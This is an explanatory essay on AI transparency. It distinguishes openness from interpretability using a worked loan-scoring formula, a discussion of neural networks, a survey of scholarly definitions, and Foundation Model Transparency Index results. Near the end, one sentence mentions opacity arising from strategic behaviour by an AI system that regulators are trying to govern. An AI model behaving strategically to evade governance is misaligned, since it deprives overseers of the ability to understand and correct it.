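# Openness and Interpretability as Two Parts of AI Transparency

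## What openness and interpretability mean

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) covers both openness and interpretability. Openness means informing people that a system is in use, who made it and for what purpose, and what data, code and parameters lie behind it. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how the system turns inputs into outputs, including which factors matter and how much. Disclosing information makes a system open but not always interpretable. A bank could publish every file behind a system that nobody can follow, or keep secret a rule simple enough to apply by hand.

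The word "transparent" already has both meanings in ordinary English. Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a public-sector guide from the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, starts from the dictionary: an object is transparent when one can see through it, and a situation or process is transparent when it is open to inspection and free from secrets. Leslie turns the first sense into interpretability, which means knowing how and why a model behaved as it did in a given case. Leslie extends the second sense to require that the people responsible justify the system by showing that its design and results are ethically permissible, fair and safe. Openness is the simpler part of this second sense and does not require justification, since a lender can disclose everything about a system it could never justify.

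### A lender's formula

Most AI systems are built around a model, a mathematical procedure that computes an output, such as a score, a label or the next word of a sentence, from a set of facts. These facts are its input factors ("features" in the technical literature), and the numbers the procedure uses to combine them are its parameters. In older software, a programmer wrote the rules, so anyone with access to the code could work out what the program would do. Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, contrasts this with machine learning, where people supply the data and the computer comes up with the rules. The computer does this during training by adjusting the parameters until the outputs fit past examples.

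Suppose a lender has trained a very small model on the records of its past borrowers, and now scores each applicant like this:

score = 300 + 2 × income in thousands − 40 × missed payments + 5 × years at address

The model has three input factors and four parameters (300, 2, −40 and 5). The lender approves anyone who scores 350 or more, a cut-off it chose independently of training. An applicant with an income of 30 thousand, two missed payments and four years at the same address scores 300 + 60 − 80 + 20 = 300, so the lender refuses the application.

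### What the applicant learns at each step of openness

How much the applicant can find out depends on how much the lender discloses. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026) criticise the habit of treating an algorithm as either "disclosed" or "not disclosed". They propose adjusting disclosure separately for four elements: the system's general characteristics, its data, its code and the model itself. A simple notice that AI is in use belongs before these four, and it comes first in *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, one of the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation.

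Notice is easy to give, but organizations can easily omit it. Walmsley mentions that the airline Aer Lingus used a chatbot to handle customers' first messages on Twitter and disclosed this only if a customer asked directly. Without notice, a loan applicant may well assume that a loan officer read the file. With notice, the applicant knows that a computer produced a score, and so at least knows what to ask about.

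The next step is to disclose who made the system, what it is for and what its limits are. In *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, five radiology societies jointly ask for this kind of information about medical software: what it is for, under what conditions it should work as intended, and how accurate it should be. The loan applicant might learn that an outside firm built the score to predict repayment of personal loans and never checked it on self-employed people. A self-employed applicant would then have grounds for a complaint, even without knowing how the score is calculated. Cofone and Strandburg would also disclose the system's error rates at this step, overall and for each social group, because publishing them reveals no trade secrets and helps nobody cheat. They also recognise that a general description can settle little. If a firm describes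 its hiring algorithm as committed to "fairness", a reader still cannot tell whether the training data favoured one group.

The applicant would need the data to find out which past borrowers the lender learned from and to ask whether they resemble the people now applying. In these records, the average applicant has an income of 40 thousand, 0.5 missed payments, and eight years at the same address. This applicant is worse off on all three measures but still cannot tell which of them hurt the application.

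The code shows that the program multiplies each of three factors by a stored number, adds the results to a starting value and compares the total with 350. So the applicant learns the cut-off and that the program uses no other information, such as a postcode or surname. This is very useful, but only to someone who can read the code. *What is transparency?*, part of the free online course Ethics of AI, prints a page of statistical code to illustrate that most people could do nothing with it, and adds that even the exact algorithm clarifies little for someone without access to the data.

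Finally, the applicant gets the parameters, which are the four stored numbers. The applicant can now reproduce the score of 300 and see that it is 50 points short of approval. With one fewer missed payment, the score would be 340, which is still too low. With none, it would be 380, which is enough. If the missed payments stay the same, the applicant would need another 25 thousand of income or ten more years at the address.

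Developers of large AI models do not follow these steps in order. Many release the parameters, called "weights", but not the data. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, whatever else its developer withholds. Open source AI also requires terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the system, and access to more than the parameters. *What Carries Forward? (2026)*, an audit of what developers disclose about training, relies on this distinction and notes that assessments of openness separate available weights from access to data, code and documentation.

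Companies that let anyone download their models' parameters can still leave the public poorly informed about much else. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 items of public information about their main models and how they build and distribute them. Two developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81. Three others, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, below the mean of about 41 for all 13 companies, open and closed.

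### From a coefficient to a relative weight

The sizes of the coefficients (the parameters that multiply factors) don't show on their own which factors matter most, because a coefficient's size depends on the unit the lender chose for that factor. Leaving the sign aside, missed payments have a coefficient of 40 and income has one of 2, but that doesn't mean missed payments matter twenty times as much. The 2 means two points per thousand of income. If the lender recorded income in single units of currency, the coefficient would be 0.002, and in tens of thousands it would be 20, but every applicant's score would stay the same.

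How much a factor counted is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and that of a reference applicant. The average applicant is a natural choice of reference, and scores 300 + 80 − 20 + 40 = 400. The refused applicant scores 100 points lower, and the factors account for the gap as follows.

| Factor | Applicant | Average | Difference | Points per unit | Points lost | Share of gap |
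|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 30 | 40 | 10 | 2 | 20 | 20% |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| Years at address | 4 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 20% |

Missed payments account for 60% of the shortfall, three times as much as income. This relative weight doesn't depend on the units. Measuring income in single units instead of thousands makes the difference a thousand times larger and the coefficient a thousand times smaller, so their product stays the same.

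Which factor matters most depends on the case. Suppose a second applicant has an income of 20 thousand, no missed payments and four years at the address. This applicant scores 360, which is enough for the loan but 40 points below average. Income lowers the score by 40 points and the short stay by another 20, while the clean payment record raises it by 20. Income matters most here, although the formula is the same. Walmsley distinguishes "type" functional transparency, which concerns how a system weighs its factors in general, from "token" functional transparency, which concerns why it gave one person a particular result. Walmsley's example is COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to estimate, from answers to 137 questions, the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. A prisoner with a high score might reasonably ask both how the program weighs family against education and why it produced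 that score on that occasion.

Getting the 60% for the lender's applicant took some work beyond disclosure. The coefficients came from the last step of openness and the averages from the data, but someone still had to work out which numbers to multiply together. This was easy because the model is so simple. Leslie gives three reasons why a straight-line formula is easy to interpret, and all three apply to the lender's formula. Each missed payment lowers the score by the same 40 points, more income never lowers it, and there are only three factors to keep in mind.

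*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (2023)*, a catalogue for assessing AI applications, also requires the factors themselves to be interpretable. If the third factor had been a "segment index" bought from a data broker, the applicant could have done the same calculations but would have learned only that a segment index of 4 was too low.

### Why the same disclosure leaves a neural network unread

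The lender could replace the formula with a large neural network and disclose just as much: the notice, the maker and limits, the data, the code, and every parameter. Like the formula, a neural network computes weighted sums of its inputs, but it then applies a nonlinear function to each sum and feeds the results into further weighted sums, layer after layer.

A single nonlinear step is enough to stop a model's coefficients from showing how much each input affects the score. Suppose the program first computes income in thousands minus 20 × missed payments, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, multiplies by 3 and adds 300. Our applicant gets 30 − 40 = −10, which becomes zero, so the score is 300. A raise of 5 thousand changes nothing, since 35 − 40 is still negative. Someone with the same income and no missed payments scores 390, and the same raise would add 15 points. An extra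 thousand of income therefore adds three points for this person and none for our applicant, and no parameter by itself gives either figure.

A patient reader can still follow the calculation when it has one bend, but a large network has a great many bends, and most of its sums take in the results of earlier sums, which have no everyday name like "income". Leslie describes how the effect of any one input comes to depend on the values of the others, which makes it extremely difficult to follow. The number of parameters is a further obstacle. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) traces the growth of language models from 117 million parameters in OpenAI's GPT-1 of 2018 to 671 billion in DeepSeek-R1 and 1 trillion in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, both flagship models of 2025. Reading DeepSeek-R1's parameters at one per second would take about 21,000 years, and the numbers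 alone would not explain how the model works.

In a sense, nothing in such a network is hidden. Every step is a fixed operation on known numbers, and Leslie accepts that even a network with a hundred million parameters is formally a "mathematical glass box". But the reader doesn't know what role each part plays in producing the result. PyKale's *System transparency*, a course text on machine learning, describes a similar gap. People can usually name the inputs that a complex model relies on, but they struggle to tell from its formula how those inputs become outputs, or under what conditions it gives a particular output. The text also treats interpretability as relative to the reader. Someone must be able to multiply to interpret even the lender's first formula, and a more complex model takes more technical skill.

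With the network's parameters and a big enough computer, the applicant or anyone else can still run the network, change an input and see how the score changes. Attribution methods use this access to divide an output among the factors. But outsiders also lose a way to check the model. With the three-factor formula, they could rerun the fitting on the published data and see whether it gives −40. *Can Open Be Too Open? (2026)*, a paper on the security of fully published language models, finds that this check fails for those models because their training is hard to reproduce. An auditor may therefore be unable to connect the weights to the published data and training process, and could spend part of the audit on material that the developer never used. Openness removes secrecy, but it can leave a model as hard to understand as before.

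### Other names for the division

Several authors divide the subject in roughly this way, under different labels. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, sorts by the type of question asked. Interpretability covers how a model functions and how it produced a particular output, and its methods explain or approximate the model's behaviour. Mittelstadt uses "transparency" for questions about how people designed and tested the system and who governs it. Transparency frameworks answer these by giving information about training data, models and their uses. Walmsley distinguishes "outward" transparency, about a system's relation to its developers, users and the media, from "functional" transparency, about its inner workings, including how it weights and combines factors. These two categories come close to openness and interpretability.

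Released parameters fit awkwardly into both schemes. They are part of a model's inner workings, not a fact about the institution or its procedures, but downloading them does not in itself give a person any understanding of the model. Treating their release as the last step of openness avoids the problem, because that step only requires people to have the parameters, not to understand them.

Outside such schemes, usage is inconsistent. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, call transparency the most widely cited principle in AI ethics and start from the premise that there is little agreement on what it means. But their survey of 400 end-users, AI builders and policymakers found that all three groups had similar ideas of what transparency means and what it should achieve, centred on accuracy and privacy. Published definitions still differ. Mei, Saxon and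 colleagues (2023), in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, list seven, from the disclosure of how a company collects data to explanations of how a system functions, and say that policymakers and engineers misunderstand each other as a result.

"Explainability" is the most common source of confusion because it overlaps with interpretability. Hohensinner and colleagues define interpretability as a passive property, the degree to which people can understand a model's internals directly, and explainability as an active process of producing reasons for the model's outputs, often afterwards. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a review of medical uses, adopts nearly the same working definitions. *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities* defines the terms more socially, with one party explaining so that another can interpret. It treats transparency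 as the broadest concept, covering both and much else. However, *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey, reports that neither term has a formal definition in AI and that many researchers use them interchangeably.

Some publications use "transparency" to mean only openness or only interpretability. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* defines it as the degree to which stakeholders receive appropriate information about a system, which is openness, and places the important factors behind a result under explainability. In *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the transparency dimension covers the model's internal processes, which is interpretability, while whether an application reveals itself as AI falls under a separate heading, autonomy and control.

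"Openness" also has more than one meaning. At the level of the model, Smith and colleagues use it to mean making parameters and architecture public, and they use "visibility" for notice that AI is present. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems (2022)* uses openness as the broader category that includes transparency and explainability.

Hohensinner and colleagues class open-weight models as "transparent", though they say that language models of this size are not inherently interpretable. This usage is probably the one most likely to mislead a newcomer. If a rule allowed lenders to use only transparent models, a downloadable network with 671 billion parameters would comply under this usage. Under the usage in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the three-factor formula could comply even if the lender never told any applicant that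 it existed.

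## The case for treating the two separately

Much of the case for treating openness and interpretability separately relies on two imagined lenders. One publishes a large neural network, and the other scores applicants with the three-factor formula but keeps it secret.

### The independence argument

Both properties come in degrees, so call a system open or interpretable if it passes some agreed threshold. The argument then has two premises.

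1. A system can be open without being interpretable, like the published network.
2. A system can be interpretable without being open, like the secret formula.

If "open" meant "interpretable", neither kind of system could exist, so either premise alone refutes that definition. Together, the premises also show that neither property is an ingredient of the other, in the way that having four equal sides is an ingredient of being a square. If interpretability were an ingredient of openness, every open system would be interpretable, which contradicts premise 1. Premise 2 rules out the reverse. Anyone who defines one property by the other will therefore misclassify some systems. Similarly, a rule that ensures openness may not ensure interpretability, because it permits the published network, and a rule that ensures interpretability permits the secret formula.

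Some related terms fail this test. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines interpretability as understanding a model's inner workings and explainability as connecting those workings to existing scientific knowledge. For example, cosmologists have simple formulas for the density of dark matter halos. They know how each parameter changes the curve but not why the curve has that shape, so the formulas are interpretable without being explainable. Gambhir and colleagues think the reverse generally does not exist, because a physicist has to identify some part of a model's workings before connecting it to physics, so explainability in their sense requires some interpretability.

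*Varieties of Transparency*, by Andrada, Clowes and Smart, quotes the philosopher Michael Wheeler applying the same two-way test to tools. People may understand exactly how a device works while it is broken and constantly in their way. They may also have no idea how a device works, yet use it so fluently that they stop noticing it. Wheeler calls this a "double dissociation" between two senses of "transparent".

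The argument needs only one possible case of each kind, so it doesn't show how often real systems have one property without the other, or whether more of one tends to bring more of the other. Height and weight are independent in this sense, though tall people tend to weigh more.

Premise 2 is the easier one to attack. Gambhir and colleagues hold that nobody can interpret an inaccessible model, however simple its mechanism. They treat access, openness, documentation and reproducibility as independent of mechanistic interpretability, which is the analysis of a model's computations in terms of basic mathematical steps, algorithms or circuits. But they count all of these towards interpretability in their broad sense, because fully understanding a model's structure depends on them too. They therefore rank proprietary models at the bottom, below deep neural networks, which would put the lender's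 secret formula below a published network with billions of parameters.

That ranking makes sense for the applicant but very little sense for the bank. "Interpretable" may mean that a person who had the model could follow it, in which case premise 2 is true, since the lender's own staff follow the formula easily. Or it may mean that a particular person can follow the model with the access they have now. On that reading, premise 2 fails for the applicant, and access becomes a precondition of interpretability. Premise 1 holds on either reading, because publishing a model is not enough to make it understandable. A regulator who wants applicants to understand their scores must still require that the model be both published and understandable.

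### Why each one fails, and who can fix it

A system that isn't open usually has a different problem from one that isn't interpretable. Several authors start from Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*, which identifies three sources of opacity. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on AI in medicine, summarises them. The first is intentional concealment, where developers keep components such as the training data inside their organisation. The second is technical illiteracy, where users lack the knowledge to make sense of the model. The third is cognitive mismatch, where the model's mathematical optimisation, over a very large number of dimensions, does not fit the way people reason. Concealment is a lack of openness, and cognitive mismatch is a lack of interpretability. Technical illiteracy is harder to classify, which makes it the best objection to dividing transparency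 into two parts.

Secrecy is not specific to machine learning. A loan officer who refuses to say why an application failed keeps the same kind of secret as a lender with a hidden algorithm. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) traces the complaint to a US government committee that declared in 1973 that no system of personal records should have its existence kept secret. The paper distinguishes this kind of secrecy from secrecy about how a known system operates, which is roughly the difference between giving notice and taking the later steps of openness. It defines a model as inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that they defy practical inspection. Its working test is whether a person can work out mentally how the model would respond to different inputs, which even someone with the whole model and the expertise to read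 it may be unable to do.

Older, hand-written software could be secret without being inscrutable. Walmsley repeats Scott Robbins's point that such software stayed opaque only if the institution did not want people to know how it made decisions. Machine learning added a kind of opacity that can arise without anyone intending it.

The two problems also need different people to solve them. The lender's directors could end the secrecy around their network immediately by publishing it. To make it easier to follow, an engineer would have to replace it with a simpler model, or researchers would have to work out what its parts do.

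Directors and engineers also have different reasons to resist transparency. As Selbst and Barocas explain, a firm keeps trade-secret protection only while it deliberately restricts disclosure, and it may fear that applicants who know the rule will manipulate their answers. Neither concern is a reason to avoid a simple model that the firm keeps secret. The usual objection to simple models is that they might predict less accurately. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) concedes this, though it describes easily interpreted models as the main way to address inscrutability. The possible loss of accuracy is a reason to keep a complex model, but it does not justify the lender in withholding the documents about that model.

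So a remedy for one problem may not solve the other. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) notes that intentional secrecy can be hard to solve and that people may not always want to solve it, whereas explanation tools can help with both illiteracy and mismatch. If the lender added such a tool to its secret network, its staff would learn something about how the network works, but applicants would still learn nothing. A disclosure law would give applicants the network without making it easier to understand.

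### Different questions

Lawyers have long made both demands of human officials. *How is 'transparency' understood by legal scholars and the machine learning community?* (Yeung and Weller, 2018) starts with the principle that a state must publish its laws, so that people can know in advance what the law requires and act accordingly. The law also often requires a decision-maker to give reasons: which factors counted, how much weight each had, and how together they led to the decision. Borrowing from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, Yeung and Weller distinguish reasons from information. "It is 4 pm" is information, but it doesn't explain why anything happened. Similarly, a lender's notice that it uses AI doesn't explain why it made a particular decision.

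Yeung and Weller report that machine-learning researchers increasingly make a similar distinction in different terms. These researchers use "transparency" for the ability to inspect a system's inner details, for example by seeing all of its code, and "interpretability" for how intelligible the system is to an individual who wants to know why it produced an output. When a lawyer and an engineer both ask for transparency, the lawyer may therefore want reasons while the engineer wants the code.

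Some fertility clinics now use machine learning to analyse time-lapse images of developing embryos and help choose which one to transfer. *Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment* (Koplin, Johnston and colleagues, 2024) separates two questions that this raises, whether people can understand why the algorithm made a decision and whether they know that AI was used at all. The paper traces both to the same discomfort with having important decisions made in ways we do not understand, but treats them separately because they call for different kinds of transparency and different steps to achieve them.

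The arguments that Koplin and colleagues collect make a good case for treating the two questions separately, because arguments about one have little bearing on the other. Much of the dispute about interpretability is about accuracy. Koplin and colleagues report Alex John London's argument that a treatment's effectiveness matters more than an understanding of its mechanism. London points out that doctors prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser without knowing how it works. The dispute about notifying patients is about consent. One could argue that patients already agreed to embryo selection when they chose the treatment, and that AI is simply one more tool. Koplin and colleagues answer that some patients may object strongly to AI in something as intimate as reproduction. They see no good reason to override such patients, whether or not the objection is rational, just as doctors accept a Jehovah's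 Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion.

If London is right, a clinic has a reason to use an accurate model that nobody understands, but no reason to hide its use from patients. Similarly, doctors prescribe lithium without fully understanding how it works, but their patients know they are taking it.

### How far the published divisions agree

None of these authors divides the subject at exactly the same place. The table sets their terms beside openness and interpretability.

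| Work | Nearest to openness | Nearest to interpretability | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burrell | Intentional concealment | Cognitive mismatch | Technical illiteracy is a third source |
| Selbst and Barocas | Secrecy of existence or operation | Inscrutability | Their main contrast is between inscrutable and nonintuitive models |
| Walmsley | Outward transparency | Functional transparency | A trade secret can block functional transparency |
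| Yeung and Weller, on machine-learning usage | Ability to inspect inner details | Intelligibility to an individual | Inspection leaves out notice, maker and purpose |
| Koplin and colleagues | Knowing that AI was used | Knowing why it decided | Notice is only the first step of openness |
| Gambhir and colleagues | Access, openness, documentation, reproducibility | Mechanistic interpretability | Their broad "interpretability" includes both columns |

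Walmsley's distinction between outward and functional transparency looks like the closest match to openness and interpretability, but it sorts by topic, whereas Burrell sorts by cause. Outward transparency covers the values behind a system, honest descriptions of what it can do, and notice that it is a machine. Walmsley thinks honesty is enough to achieve all of these, while functional transparency is much harder and sometimes undesirable. But COMPAS, the prisoner-scoring program, fails to be functionally transparent at least partly because its owner treats the calculations as a trade secret, an obstacle that publishing them would remove at once.

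Walmsley's two reasons for sometimes avoiding functional transparency mix openness and interpretability in the same way. The first is that people can game a rule they know. A job applicant who knows that a CV filter favours certain universities, for example, can type "Oxford" or "Cambridge" in invisible white text. This is a reason to keep a rule secret, however simple the rule is. The second is that people use machine learning to find patterns they did not already know about, and may lose that advantage if they insist on models they can fully follow. This is a reason to accept a complex model, but it has no bearing on whether to publish the model. Walmsley does say that the line between outward and functional transparency need not be sharp.

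Selbst and Barocas focus less on the difference between secrecy and inscrutability than on a problem that can remain when a model is neither secret nor inscrutable. Suppose the lender published its formula with one more term, adding 15 points for anyone who applied before noon. Every applicant could calculate the score, but nobody could say why the time of day should predict repayment. Selbst and Barocas call such a model nonintuitive. They argue that describing its rules more clearly would not help, because people want to know why the rules are what they are. They therefore recommend that developers document how they built the model, including the options they rejected. Disclosing this documentation is a form of openness, so openness can help explain why a model has the rules it does, even when the model is already perfectly interpretable.

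Andrada and colleagues group openness and interpretability under one heading, "information transparency." It covers disclosure about a system's algorithms and data, as well as the obscurity of neural networks, which they treat as one cause of missing information. This grouping makes sense for someone who only wants to know what information is missing. It is less useful for deciding what to do, because an owner can release an existing document but not an explanation that nobody has worked out yet. Andrada and colleagues partly accept this, calling it a formidable technical challenge to get such information, but they add that the difficulty does not excuse designers or owners.

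### Whether two parts are enough

Technical illiteracy, Burrell's second source of opacity, seems to be neither secrecy nor inscrutability. When an applicant can't read the lender's published code, nobody is withholding anything, and the three-factor program isn't too complex to understand.

*Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023) treats literacy as a separate facet. The other three are explanation (technical methods for making models understandable), mediation (the words, pictures and symbols that carry an explanation to people), and legal trade-offs between scrutiny and secrecy. Literacy and legal trade-offs correspond to Burrell's illiteracy and concealment, while explanation and mediation both deal with the mismatch. *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson and Heintz, 2020) had treated openness and explainability as neighbouring concepts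 and listed further aspects, such as the obscure routes by which personal data travels between companies.

Some of the evidence that Larsson and colleagues cite supports this objection. Several studies indicate that most consumers do not understand the notices that tell them how companies collect and use their data. Others suggest that people disregard the information because there is so much of it. In these cases, disclosure fails even though no complex model is involved. Expertise doesn't fully solve the problem either, since Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists tend to misuse visual explanations and trust them too much.

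The applicant who cannot read the program has access to it but does not understand it, and the same is true of an expert facing a giant network. Illiteracy and inscrutability are therefore both causes of a lack of understanding, while secrecy causes a lack of access. Illiteracy and inscrutability also overlap. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which follows Burrell in tying opacity to users as well as systems, points out that people who are competent in principle may still be unable to examine a model because it has so many nodes and weights. Training therefore cannot always make a model understandable. For affected people who never get that training, *The Tyranny of Data?* suggests advice from independent experts.

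One objection to this answer is that openness means informing people, and an applicant who receives a page of code has hardly been informed of anything. Yeung and Weller present Raz's view that a lecture on laser radiation for university students is still an explanation when given to a primary school class, even though the children can't use it. Disclosure can likewise be useless to the people who receive it, so a sensible disclosure rule would require plain language. Openness then does include some understanding, but only of what the lender says about its system. An applicant can fully understand the sentence "a neural network scored you, and we trained it on past borrowers" without understanding how the network scored anyone.

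Other authors subdivide interpretability itself. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets aside concealment and information that users cannot read, and considers only the opacity that troubles skilled people. Creel finds three kinds of transparency there:

- functional transparency, which is knowing what algorithm a program carries out (a narrower use of the phrase than Walmsley's);
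- structural transparency, which is knowing how the code carries it out;
- run transparency, which is knowing what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data.

Creel argues that each type of transparency can exist without the others, which applies the independence argument to narrower categories. Climate modellers add patches that make a model work without a principled justification, and these obscure what algorithm it follows. Scientists found coding errors in two standard cosmology packages only when they ran the same model on both and compared the results. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and reading the code would not reveal this.

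*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) divides the subject differently, between the function a network has learned and the process of learning it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) extends Burrell's approach to AI governance and identifies six forms of opacity, one of which comes from strategic behaviour by the system that regulators are trying to govern.

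The two-part division is consistent with all of this. Biologists can divide animals into vertebrates and invertebrates and then separate birds from fish. Creel invites readers to add finer classes within the three. A longer list would refute the two-part division only if it included something that belonged to neither part or could not be sorted between them.

As well as "seeing into" a system, Andrada and colleagues describe "transparency-in-use", where a skilled user focuses on the task and stops noticing the tool. This kind of transparency is neither openness nor interpretability, since a driver who follows a sat-nav without thinking about it may know nothing about who made it or how it works.

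Run transparency looks more like a mixture of openness and interpretability. Creel's example is a risk score that uses arrest records in a country where the chance of arrest for the same crime differs by race. To find the bias, an analyst has to know how the police and courts collected the data, which neither the algorithm nor the code would show. An owner can disclose that history, and knowing it is also part of understanding the result. The division still works if it separates having information from understanding the system, because one fact can serve both. But a regulator cannot sort documents into those for openness and those for interpretability.

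A more practical worry is that the division gives owners an excuse not to disclose information. Cofone and Strandburg think that people exaggerate how far technical opacity prevents useful disclosure, and they warn that decision-makers may use it to avoid accountability. Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool supports their view. It learned from years of CVs, most of them from men, and marked down CVs containing words associated with women. Walmsley remarks that the training data made it relatively easy to see what had gone wrong. The lender might likewise say truthfully that its network is too complex to explain, but still withhold records that would show whose data the network had learned from. Applicants cannot tell how much of their ignorance is due to the network's complexity and how much to the lender's withholding until the lender discloses what it has.

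## The view that disclosure comes first

People who want both openness and interpretability still have to decide which to demand first. The case for starting with openness is largely practical. If a customer or government insists, a company can publish its data sources within months, but it can't explain its neural network in that time if no researcher knows how.

Disclosure covers the company as well as the model. Even if researchers worked out what every part of the lender's network does, applicants still wouldn't know how long the lender keeps their files, what it paid for its data, or what happens to an employee who reports a fault. Most of these choices leave no trace in the network's parameters.

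Companies are also easier to compare on what they disclose than on how well anyone understands their models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, notes that nobody has the standardised data needed to track progress on explainability. But researchers have published scores for companies' disclosure since 2023.

### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures

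These scores come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model, such as the ones behind chatbots, that companies build other products on. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour, computing power and money. Another 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. One indicator covers which web crawler a company uses and how a website can opt out. Others cover the company's five largest government contracts and its policy on protecting whistleblowers.

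The team asked 23 companies for a report on their flagship models, and seven sent one. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and one company explained that it did not see itself as an AI developer. The team compiled reports for six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, from public documents that human researchers and an AI agent searched for.

Two team members then scored every item independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. This is good evidence that people can check disclosure consistently, at least when the criteria are precise. Each company then had a week to respond to its scores, and the exchanges that followed raised scores by almost 10 points on average and by 19 for AI21 Labs. The index therefore partly measures how much effort a company puts into responding.

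The mean score was about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about what goes into their models, earning on average 9 of the 34 points, compared with 18 of the 36 for use and effects. All 13 publish their terms of use, but eight earned no points on the size, composition and availability of their training data. No company disclosed how much that data overlaps with the tests used to advertise its model, even though a model can do well on a test simply because it saw the questions in training.

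IBM and Writer were the only companies to disclose what their models cost. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and only $2 million for the final main training run. Interpretability research wouldn't supply such figures, and Wan and colleagues point out that they are very hard to estimate from outside the company.

The mean was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, then dropped sharply in 2025, but the three figures don't measure quite the same thing. In 2024, the team began asking companies for reports, which the companies used to publish new information on an average of 16.6 items each. In 2025, the team rewrote the test, so that of the 100 items, 55 are new, 36 are altered and 9 are unchanged. Some became harder to satisfy. For example, a company could once earn a point for a loose description of what its model can do, but must now list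 the abilities it specifically trained for.

The set of companies changed too. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, gives the scores of the four newcomers as 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the 2025 mean would be about 49. But part of the decline is real. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta fell from 60 to 31 after releasing no technical report for its flagship Llama 4. The 2025 edition was still the latest when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) covered it in October 2026.

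Even a score of 100 would not show that anyone understands the model. The items that come closest cover a detailed description of its architecture and whether users can see the intermediate text it generates before answering. IBM earned both points, but neither requires anyone to know why Granite gives the answers it does. A developer can also earn a point without the public learning the fact in question. If a cloud provider holds the energy figures, for example, the developer earns the point by saying so and naming the provider.

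A published document also may not help the people who need it most. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 53% of the 94 AI builders said that current transparency practices reflect their needs very well, but only 28% of the 250 end-users did. Smith and colleagues suggest that builders have more influence over which documents companies produce. This gap weakens the case for disclosure in general, but not for better disclosure, since the end-users were asking for more information they could use.

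### Why downloadable parameters are not enough

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), by members of the index team, calls a model "open" if its weights are public and a company "transparent" if it discloses significant information about its practices. Public debate often treats a company as open once it lets people download its model, but openness in the wider sense of informing people is closer to what the team calls transparency.

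In the 2025 scores, the five companies with downloadable flagship models average 50, and the other eight average 35. That lead is entirely due to IBM, which scored 95, and AI21 Labs, which scored 66. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, average 30, which is lower than the average for the eight companies whose flagship models can't be downloaded. Writer, one of those eight, scored higher than AI21 Labs.

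This is possible because releasing the parameters earns only one point in a hundred. DeepSeek received three of the four points for basic information about its model, but none for monitoring the model after release or for describing who uses it. Alibaba received none of the five points on risks. Someone who downloads these models can run and study them, but won't find out from the parameters what the developer tested before release or what went wrong afterwards.

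The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) makes a different complaint, about what people can do with the model. The organisation maintains the definition of open source software, which it bases on four freedoms: to use, study, modify and share a program without asking permission. It agrees that open weights are a gain, because users can run the model on their own machines or train it further on their own data without sharing it. But users can't fully study the model or modify it freely without the training code and a proper account of the training data, so they have only part of the evidence for why it gives a certain answer.

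This definition of open source AI adds the training code and either the training data or a detailed account of how the developer assembled that data. The Open Source Initiative's example is Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2. Researchers inserted new information into Olmo's training data and tracked how the model memorised or forgot it, which they could not have done with the weights alone.

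*Can Open Be Too Open?* sets a stricter standard. It counts data as open only if the developer publishes all or most of it, or identifies the sources and mixture precisely enough for others to rebuild most of it.

| Type of release | Parameters | Training code | Training data | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | No | No | No | GPT-5, Claude |
| Open-weight | Yes | Not required | Not required | Llama 4, DeepSeek V4 |
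| Open source AI (Open Source Initiative) | Yes | Yes | The data or a detailed account of it | Olmo |
| Fully transparent (*Can Open Be Too Open?*) | Yes | Yes | All or most of it | Olmo, Apertus 1.5 |

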